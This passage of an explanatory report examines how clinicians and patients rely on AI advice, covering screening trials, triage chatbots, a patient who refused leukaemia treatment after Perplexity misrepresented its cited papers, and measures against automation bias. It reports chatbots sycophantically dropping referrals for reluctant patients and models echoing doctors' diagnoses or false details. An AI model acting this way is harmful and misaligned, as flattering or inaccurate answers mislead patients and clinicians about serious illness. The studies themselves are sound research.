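Other studies suggest that clinicians tend to use AI to support what they already think. In one that Rosbach and colleagues describe, clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the system's explanations to justify their first decision, but kept it even when the explanations contradicted it. In another, psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion. Experience may therefore help experts resist an AI error that conflicts with their own judgement, but make them more receptive to AI output that confirms a mistake they have already made.

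Clinicians can also seek out confirmation, as people do in the number game. In an experiment by Mendel and colleagues, 13% of psychiatrists searched for further information in a way that favoured their first diagnosis, which made a wrong diagnosis more likely. A language model makes this easier, because a psychiatrist can ask it for evidence for her diagnosis and get a page of it in seconds.

The systems in these medical studies produced the same output whatever the clinician thought. A sycophantic model would confirm more mistakes. In the worked example, false confirmations rose from 6 to 26 in 100 cases. We don't know whether each false confirmation would also be more persuasive, but a language model can repeat the doctor's own reasoning and add to it, which an estimate beside an image can't.

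### A patient who refused treatment

The case of Joe Riley shows how difficult it can be to correct a belief that an AI system supports. Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which often progresses slowly. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him that August that it was time to start treatment. Riley wanted to think about it, and came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia turns into an aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of the complication in Riley's symptoms, laboratory results or scans.

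Riley had been asking several AI tools about his illness, and he especially liked Perplexity, a search engine that answers in text and cites its sources. He knew he should not rely on AI alone, and he often read the papers it cited. In July 2025, his son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, told him the Perplexity report might contain invented claims. Riley sent back one of the cited papers as proof.

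The paper was real, but the report misrepresented the research it cited. Ben Riley wrote to two specialists whose research the report summarised. One, David Bond, did not recognise his own work in the summary and thought some of the percentages were made up. Both advised Riley to listen to his oncologist. Users of such tools are usually told to check the sources, but doing so had not protected Riley, because he lacked the medical training to see that the papers didn't support the claims.

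Manoranjan and colleagues interpret the case as sycophancy, in which the AI reinforced what Riley already believed. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, his son Ben writes that Riley believed he had the complication because Perplexity told him so. If Perplexity raised the idea first, the mistake began as ordinary deference to a false statement, but if Riley raised it, Perplexity confirmed his own error. Neither the essay nor The Star reproduces the first conversation, so it is unclear who raised the idea. Both explanations could be true, since once Riley believed he had the complication, his later questions would probably have reflected that belief.

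How much the AI changed the outcome is just as uncertain. Riley had lived with an unexplained chronic illness for decades and distrusted the medical system. His son thinks that without AI he might have found some other research to justify refusing treatment, and writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." But he thinks using AI likely made his father's health decline faster.

The specialists' replies did not persuade Riley to start treatment. He agreed only several months later, about a year after Marzbani first recommended it, when his condition had become much worse. The treatment quickly lowered his white blood cell count, but by then he was too frail to tolerate it well and asked for a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, and the leukaemia was one of the official causes of death.

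## Consequences for sorting slides, scans and patients

The number of patients a biased system harms depends on how the hospital uses it. The system may advise a reader on each case, as in most of the experiments described so far. It may instead order the queue, so that radiologists first read the scans it marks as urgent. Or it may filter out the scans and slides it classifies as normal, so that nobody looks at them.

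Suppose the system tends to label one kind of cancer negative. A reader can still find the cancer if the system only gives advice, and how often she does depends on how often she follows that advice. She has no chance to find it if the system removes the cases it labels negative before she sees them.

If an AI system orders the reading queue and misses a cancer, that patient's scan is read later. In a department that reads 500 scans a day and has 10,000 waiting, the average wait in random order is 10 days. If the system marks 1,000 scans as urgent, those wait one day on average and the rest wait 11. Patients whose cancer the system misses lose only a day on average compared with random order. But if new scans arrive faster than the department can read them and urgent ones always go first, the growing backlog consists entirely of scans the system did not mark as urgent. A reader who knows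 she is working through the low-risk pile may also look less carefully, in which case the order of the queue influences her judgement as advice would.

Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team by secure message. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The trial was too small to show whether they recovered better. If the software misses a blockage, the team gets no alert and the patient doesn't benefit from the time saved.

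In another trial that Sánchez describes, a system examined 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, without a specialist checking the images at the point of care. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about 13% of the people with the disease. A second examination would find most of the people it missed if the errors were random, but not if they were systematic.

A tendency to call cases positive causes different harms depending on how the system is used. When the system gives advice, the tendency leads to unnecessary tests. When the system sorts a queue, it delays urgent cases. If the system marks 3,000 of 10,000 scans as positive instead of 1,000, a real emergency among them waits three days on average instead of one. When the system only removes negatives, the tendency mostly wastes readers' time, because a person still looks at every positive.

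### A cancer subtype that the system always misses

An invented example shows how much the arrangement matters. Among 10,000 cases there are 100 cancers. The system marks 80 of them as positive, but the other 20 belong to a subtype that it always marks as negative. Readers working alone find 90% of both kinds, and with the system's help they find 95% of the 80 it marks as positive.

| Arrangement | Other cancers found (of 80) | Subtype found (of 20) | Total found |
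|---|---|---|---|
| readers alone | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| advice, follow rate 0.20 | 76 | 14.4 | 90.4 |
| advice, follow rate 0.31 | 76 | 12.4 | 88.4 |
| advice, follow rate 0.45 | 76 | 9.9 | 85.9 |
| nobody reads the negatives | 76 | 0 | 76 |

With the system, readers find four more of the 80 cancers but miss some of the 18 they would have found alone, in proportion to their follow rate. Total detection therefore improves only if the follow rate is below 4/18, or 22%. At a follow rate of 20%, a hospital that counted all cancers together would report a slight improvement, even though missed cancers of the subtype had risen from 2 to 5.6.

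The rate of 0.31 comes from the online volunteers who classified tissue samples. The rate of 0.45 is a rough estimate, calculated as (0.71 − 0.39) / 0.71, from the eye-tracking study of English breast screening readers. That study is closer to the example because the readers were professionals and the system's mistake was to mark nothing. But it was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

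### Why missed cases are hard to discover

A false positive usually leads to a test that exposes it, while a false negative stays hidden until the patient falls ill. The sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of episodes shows that a hospital can overlook even very frequent misses. When outside researchers checked the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays, they also found that 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, it had been in routine use without anyone recognising how poorly it performed, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. They could at least see the false alerts, but a missed episode looked like any other patient getting worse.

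Breast screening programmes have a better way to find their misses, which is to count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. But an interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake, since the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31% of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who reviewed 46 such cases judged 17% to be false negatives and found no sign of cancer in 41%. The rest had faint signs, which are easier to see for someone who knows that a cancer followed.

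An AI system's bias would therefore be hard to spot among the interval cancers. In the invented example with a follow rate of 0.31, readers miss 11.6 cancers in 10,000 cases instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The bias would be easier to see if the programme sorted interval cancers by subtype, because misses in the affected subtype rise from 2 to 7.6, but someone would first have to think of that subtype.

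### A tool that brings pathologists closer together

Despite these risks, there is good evidence that AI advice can make readers more accurate. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, asked 69 pathologists at a Swiss meeting to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in ten areas of colorectal cancer tissue. The pathologists then reassessed the same areas with a tool that highlighted the cells it classified as tumour and displayed a percentage. Experts had counted the cells by hand to establish the true values.

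The typical deviation from the true value fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Agreement among the pathologists, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.80 to 0.93. Their confidence rose from 3.67 to 4.17 on a five-point scale.

Nobody repeated the task without the tool, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. A second look is unlikely to explain all of it, because if each pathologist had averaged two independent looks, the deviation would have fallen only from 9.9 to about 7.0 points (9.9 / √2).

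The improvement persisted when the tool was slightly wrong, as expected, because a figure off by 3 points still helps someone who is typically off by 10. Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller improvement, probably because their system was far off on about half the images.

Pathologists who use a biased tool can also agree more closely on a wrong answer, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose the tool overstates the tumour share by 20 points in one type of tissue, and pathologists give its figure a weight of 0.44, as Rosbach and colleagues' experts did. For a sample with 20% tumour cells, their average estimate would be about 29%, above the 25% needed for direct DNA sequencing. Their estimates would also be closer together than without the tool.

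### What the breast screening trials measured

The largest test of an AI system in cancer screening is MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the readers. MASAI thus combined advice with partial removal, since a score below 10 removed one of the two readers.

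| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI system also reduced the number of readings by 44%. These results are clearly better than those in the invented example. The extra cancers the system helped readers find outnumbered any they missed because of a low score.

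Most of the rise in sensitivity, however, comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from fewer cancers appearing later (interval cancers). Researchers cannot know about every missed cancer, so they calculate sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, it would still have been 78.4%.

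AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would have been found later, at the next screening or after the two years of follow-up, or would never have caused symptoms. Detecting cancers that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers overdiagnosis less likely because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing, harmless cancer could fit the same description. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

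In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided before the trial to accept, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was not inferior. In the invented example with a follow rate of 0.31, missed cancers rise by 16%, which is within both that limit and the confidence interval. The trial therefore makes a net harm of this size unlikely but does not rule it out.

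It provides even less evidence about a rare subtype. Gommers and colleagues did compare subgroups. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to where they began. Interval cancers of the more aggressive types were also less frequent (43 with AI, 59 without). But the AI group and the comparison group each had fewer than 100 interval cancers in total. If a subtype made up a tenth of them and the system doubled the number missed, the count would rise from about 9 to about 18, a difference that chance alone could produce.

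MASAI's arrangement would particularly disadvantage a cancer subtype that gets low scores. If a single reader finds 70% of these cancers, two independent readers would together find 91%. A low score removes one reader, which would lower detection to 70%. If the remaining reader is also reassured by the low score, with a follow rate of 0.31, detection would fall to 48%.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of the software, the older one used in MASAI and a newer one, to past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the older version did so in 45.0% of cases and the newer in 44.5%. The update therefore brought the software closer to the readers on cancers they had already found, but not on those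 they had missed. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, although many of them probably weren't visible on the mammogram.

The trial was also limited to one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced readers did much worse than experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, so a programme with junior staff might see less benefit. Gommers says the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

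ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, tested a different arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram went to a consensus meeting if the system's score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had selected it. A system used this way can't lead the radiologists to dismiss a cancer, because they have already made their decision. If the system misses a cancer, the result is no worse than with two radiologists alone.

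ScreenTrustCAD also compared other combinations of the same readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The result for AI alone doesn't by itself justify leaving negatives unread, because an equal total doesn't mean that the same women benefit. If 10 of 100 cancers belonged to a subtype the system never recognised, it could find the other 90 and match readers who found 90% of every subtype.

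The same review describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI advice and 5.01 without it, and the number of women they called back did not change significantly. The review includes an average over all three studies, but according to the review it should not be used because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

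AI can also flag cases for people to examine again. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI system identified women at high risk of breast cancer among those with a negative mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. These extra scans could find some of the cancers that readers miss, but they would not help women with a subtype that the system rates as low risk, because those women would not be offered one.

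### Patients who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor

Sorting begins before a patient reaches a hospital, when she decides whether to go. If a chatbot wrongly persuades her to stay at home, no clinician sees her case and no clinic has a record of the mistake.

A 2026 trial tested how well language models help lay people identify a medical condition and decide where to seek care. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that models working alone on written scenarios identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right place to seek care in 56.3%. People who used the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were less likely to get the diagnosis right than a control group who could use any source.

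Excessive deference can't explain the drop in correct diagnoses, since people who copied a correct diagnosis would have done better. More probably, the model did not get all the information, or the person did not recognise the right answer among several. In an example from OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), two people described the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot told the person with the less explicit description to take aspirin and stay at home, and gave the other the opposite advice. Even perfect communication would not have ensured the right choice of care, because the models alone were wrong about it in almost half of the cases.

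The direction of such errors matters as well as their number. OPB reports on a separate study in which chatbots underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergencies. An unnecessary visit to an emergency department wastes time and money, but a doctor there will correct the mistake. Someone who wrongly stays at home has to notice for herself that she is getting worse.

A study presented at the European Respiratory Society's congress in September 2026 shows how sycophancy can cause errors in this direction. According to Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, British researchers invented seven patients with signs of obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. All seven needed a medical assessment. The researchers held 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. In half of them,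 the patient accepted the advice to see a doctor, while in the other half the same patient played down the symptoms and refused tests.

The chatbots kept to the right recommendation in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients, but in only 225 of the 350 (64%) with reluctant ones. Depending on the chatbot, lifestyle advice replaced the referral in about a quarter to a half of the conversations with reluctant patients. A developer who tested these chatbots only with cooperative patients would have missed this problem.

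The chatbots kept to the recommendation least often with the patients at greatest risk. They did so in 22% of conversations with a reluctant patient who probably had severe apnoea, and in 32% with one who had already fallen asleep at the wheel. If the researchers divided the conversations equally among the seven patients, the rate for the other five was about 79%. Only one invented patient represented each of these risks, so the wording of the two cases could explain the low rates. But there is no sign that the chatbots kept to the recommendation more often when more was at stake.

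A chatbot could accept a patient's refusal of a test and still tell her that she needs an assessment and should not drive. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, quotes an expert from the University of Edinburgh who attributes the result to a tendency to please the user, not a lack of knowledge. The conversations were simulated, so the study doesn't show how many real patients would have gone to a doctor if the chatbot had insisted.

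### Whether readers lose their skill

A hospital may become less able to catch the system's mistakes over time. The main evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 1,443 examinations without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points in adenoma detection had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors (odds ratio 0.69).

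Adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and three months of follow-up is too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse. Sánchez classes the decline as an early signal and found no other study that directly measured a loss of skill, but Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, claims that such a loss "has been documented across radiology, colonoscopy, and computational pathology alike". Sánchez's more cautious reading fits the evidence better, although Casu has no obvious interest in exaggerating the danger, since he is chief medical officer of a company that develops AI software for pathology.

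Even if AI caused the whole decline, the software could still be worth having. In a trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. If these gains and the Polish loss applied to the same hospital, the hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used the software in more than about 30% of colonoscopies, given the gain in the Repici trial, or 40%, given the gain in the Wang trial. However, the gain in the Repici trial was mainly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

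The loss would matter most in cases where the hospital relies on staff to correct the software. In the invented example, readers with a follow rate of 0.31 find 12.4 of the 20 cancers of the subtype. If their unaided detection fell from 90% to 80%, they would find only 11. This would be a different problem from the one in the tissue experiments, where volunteers kept making the system's particular mistake after they stopped seeing its labels. A reader who has become less attentive could also miss cancers that the system detects well, but only when it is switched off.

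### Records that teach the next system

Hospitals use past diagnoses to test their AI systems and train new ones, but diagnoses that readers made with a system's advice repeat some of that system's mistakes.

In the invented example, the system recognises 80 of the 100 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 80%. A hospital that doesn't know about the missed cancers can only test the system against the cancers in its records.

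| How the hospital made the diagnoses | Cancers in the records | Of these, marked by the system | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| readers alone | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| advice, follow rate 0.31 | 88.4 | 76 | 86% |
| nobody reads the negatives | 76 | 76 | 100% |

The more the system influences the diagnoses, the better it appears. In the last row it looks perfect, although it missed every cancer of the subtype.

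A new system trained on the same records could learn the old one's mistake. When readers work alone, 10% of the cancers of the subtype are recorded as healthy. With advice and a follow rate of 0.31, the share is 38%, and if nobody reads the negatives, it is 100%. In that last case, a new system that learned the records perfectly would have the same blind spot, and a larger or more modern model or more data of the same kind would not help. At 38%, the new system would learn to give such images a lower probability of cancer, but it might still mark some of them.

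These figures are illustrative. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces showed that a network can learn a human bias and enlarge it, but it did not measure how often this happens with medical records. The spending-based algorithm described earlier is a real example of a related problem. As Sánchez notes, it accurately predicted what its developers had trained it to predict, so a test against the same kind of data would not have revealed that it passed over Black patients.

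Training the new system on biopsy results would correct only the false positives, because women whose mammograms looked normal to both the system and the radiologist don't have biopsies. To correct for missed cancers, a hospital would have to find out which of these women later developed the disease, as the MASAI researchers did over two years. With that follow-up, the training scans would always be at least two years old, and the hospital may have changed its scanner or software since.

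## Measures that reduce reliance on wrong advice

A hospital that suspects its AI system is biased may have to wait years for the data needed to correct it. In the meantime, it can try to make its doctors less likely to follow the system's wrong advice. The easiest way is to tell them that the system makes mistakes.

### Warning people beforehand

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings, using the same invented disease. As before, people classified samples first with an AI system's labels and then without them. The system mislabelled every sample of one kind, which made up a sixth of the total.

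The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments used online volunteers (198 and 243), some of whom read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group who read the warning but saw no labels. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample that the system mislabelled.

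| Experiment | What people read | With labels | Afterwards, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Second | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | nothing | 30% | 28% |
| Third | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | nothing | 35% | 24% |
| Third | general warning, never any labels | 4% | 6% |

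Students who read "20% wrong" made less than half as many errors as those who read nothing, but the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. In pairwise comparisons, the two groups differed significantly only in the second half of the labelled phase, after the uninformed students had begun to follow more of the wrong labels. Students who read "20% wrong" never differed significantly from those who read "80% correct", so the experiment doesn't establish that the wording matters, although Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate. Students also made more errors when a mostly dark sample counted as positive than when a mostly light one did. An analysis that adjusted for this found no significant difference between the three groups over the whole labelled phase.

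Afterwards, the students estimated how many labels had been wrong. The uninformed group's average estimate was the most accurate, at 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Yet the uninformed students had followed more wrong labels than the other groups.

The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment but hardly helped people resist the labels in the third, where the follow rate was 0.29 with the warning and 0.32 without it. Averaged across both experiments, weighted by number of participants, the warning reduced errors by about 8 percentage points while people could see the labels.

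The warning may have done more to stop people from learning the bias. Vicente and Matute conclude this from the third experiment because, once the labels were removed, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never seen any. But it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either. In the first two experiments, the warnings also had no significant effect on how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second, people still tended to put these samples in the class the system favoured.

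These experiments can't show whether a warning makes people reject good advice, because the task was so easy that someone who ignored every label would still have classified nearly all the samples correctly. In a harder task, a person who becomes suspicious of all labels will reject some that would have corrected their own mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

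A warning that the system mislabels samples with slightly fewer dark cells than light ones would show people which samples to check. None of the three experiments tested such a warning. A hospital can give one only if it has already found the bias.

### Training clinicians

Doctors trained to evaluate a model's answers critically can still be misled by wrong ones. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating a model's answers. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

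If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on the three cases without errors, they scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. Some of that gap reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good suggestions for the same cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

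Measuring the course's effect would require a comparison with untrained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also lacks one because all of them were trained. Medical schools have begun to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot, and it notes that research on automation bias among medical students remains limited.

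Casu recommends that pathologists practise on cases where the AI system is demonstrably wrong. This is sensible, but doctors may learn less from such cases than hoped, because the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. The participants did not know whether anyone had validated the system, and the paper suggests they probably assumed someone had.

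### Answering before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to make people think before they act. Researchers who study AI advice call such steps cognitive forcing functions. A program may, for example, delay the advice or require the user to enter her own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested these functions in an influential 2021 study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that they reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

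Forcing functions, which are meant to make people stop and think, don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking less and may need such measures most.

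Answering before seeing the AI's advice also doesn't prevent people from abandoning their own answer. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, yet they still adopted some of the network's answers and gradually learned its bias. Classifying 40 samples alone before the labels appeared didn't help the volunteers in the earlier tissue experiment either.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 American physicians with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the model's answer and could revise. In both groups, the model could compare its opinion with the physician's. The group that saw the model's answer first scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.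 The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

This result may not count against answering first, because the trial did not plant any errors in the advice. The model alone scored 87%, so physicians who followed it more would usually score higher. Cases where the advice was harmful are a better test of whether answering first protects physicians. Among those who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the advice in 12 cases and rose in 52. The trial has no equivalent figures for the other group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

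Whether a forcing function is worthwhile depends on how good the advice is. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of cases and a model on 87%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the model will be right in about 22 and only the doctor in about 10. If answering before she sees the model's advice makes her 20 percentage points less likely to switch, regardless of who is right, she keeps about two more correct answers but loses about four corrections. The measure is worthwhile only if it reduces switches to wrong answers considerably more than switches to right ones, or if changing a correct diagnosis to a wrong one does more harm than leaving a wrong one in place.

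Physicians who answered first took an average of only 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

### Explaining the advice

Casu puts explanations first among his recommendations because, he argues, a pathologist can challenge reasoning she can see. But *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task. This follows from the inequality for checking, since an explanation can help by making the advice easier to check. An explanation that is as hard to assess as the original case doesn't reduce that effort, and it may make wrong advice more persuasive.

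The heatmaps in Jabbour's first study fit this pattern because they did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased models. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI systems performed together.

### Hiding or marking doubtful advice

If people can't tell which advice is wrong, software could hide the wrong advice from them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the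 software replaced predictions likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

When the model's predictions were likely to mislead them, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. This corresponds to a follow rate of about 0.19. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew that a prediction had been withheld failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

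The participants had all ticked a box to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may still have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the patient did not need treatment. Tiredness could explain part of the increase, because the cases without AI always came first. Jabbour and colleagues point out that withholding treatment may be more harmful in this illness than giving it unnecessarily, so the measure could improve accuracy and still be bad for patients.

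The software in the experiment also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no hospital would have these in advance. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. In practice, software would have to rely on something like the model's confidence. A filter based on confidence hides many correct answers, and it can miss errors because a biased model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

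Software can also show doubtful advice but flag it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They worked on six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the scores given by three language models from different families.

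The physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general warning, the light marked which suggestions to doubt. That may be why the measure worked, but the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure.

The planted errors probably made the measure look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's suggestions, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. If all four models had learned the same bias from similar data, a green light could appear beside a wrong diagnosis and make physicians more likely to accept it.

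### Asking the model before telling it the doctor's opinion

The measures so far aim to limit how much the model sways the doctor. If a hospital wants a second opinion from the model, it also has to keep the doctor's answer from influencing it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some physicians answered first and then pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the model answered first. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial and the sample is small, but the difference is very large.

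Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not reliably work. It is safer for the software to send the model the case alone, store the model's answer, and only then show it the physician's. The physician can still write down her opinion first, as long as the software withholds it until the model has answered. This keeps both first opinions independent but requires one extra query.

Handing the diagnosis to a fresh model doesn't help if the description of the case already favours one diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues had o1-mini diagnose patients who played down the symptoms that contradicted their beliefs. It was right in 85.1% of cases when it questioned these patients itself, but in only 63.7% to 75.5% when it read transcripts of their conversations with other models. With unbiased patients, the gap was smaller (87.2% compared with 77.8% to 85.2%). A fresh model therefore can't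 fully make up for an earlier model's failure to ask the right questions. When GPT-4o had questioned the biased patients, handing the diagnosis to o1-mini lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.8% to 72.8%.

### Changing the model's instructions

Zuo and colleagues also gave their six older models three kinds of instructions to offset the patients' bias.

| Instruction | Change in accuracy with biased patients (points) |
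|---|---|
| consider all relevant medical aspects | +2.5 to +5.5 |
| look for bias in what the patient says | −2.5 to +7.8 |
| separate objective from subjective information first | −7.0 to +2.5 |

Only the first instruction helped every model. It doesn't require the model to decide whether the patient is biased, which is difficult when a biased account also contains real symptoms. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did not help and made some of the weaker models worse.

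Other studies also found partial benefits. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues in which each of 300 written cases contained one false detail. Six models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers, and an instruction meant to prevent this reduced the rate to 44%. Lopez and colleagues found that adding an admission of doubt to the clinician's message brought back missing diagnoses but did not reliably remove the most dangerous next steps.

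In Ping and colleagues' experiment, supplying the correct answer in the model's instructions reduced its acceptance of false claims from 3.7% to 1.3% when the user made the claim in the first message. The reduction was much smaller when the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly. A hospital that connects its model to reliable guidelines would therefore still have to test what happens when a doctor disputes the model's answer.

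### Training against sycophancy, and models that resist correction

Developers could also train a model to agree less with users. This requires raters who notice when a user is mistaken, and examples in which the user is right, because otherwise the model could score well in training by rejecting every objection. None of the medical studies discussed so far compares the same model before and after training against sycophancy, so they don't show how well such training works in medicine.

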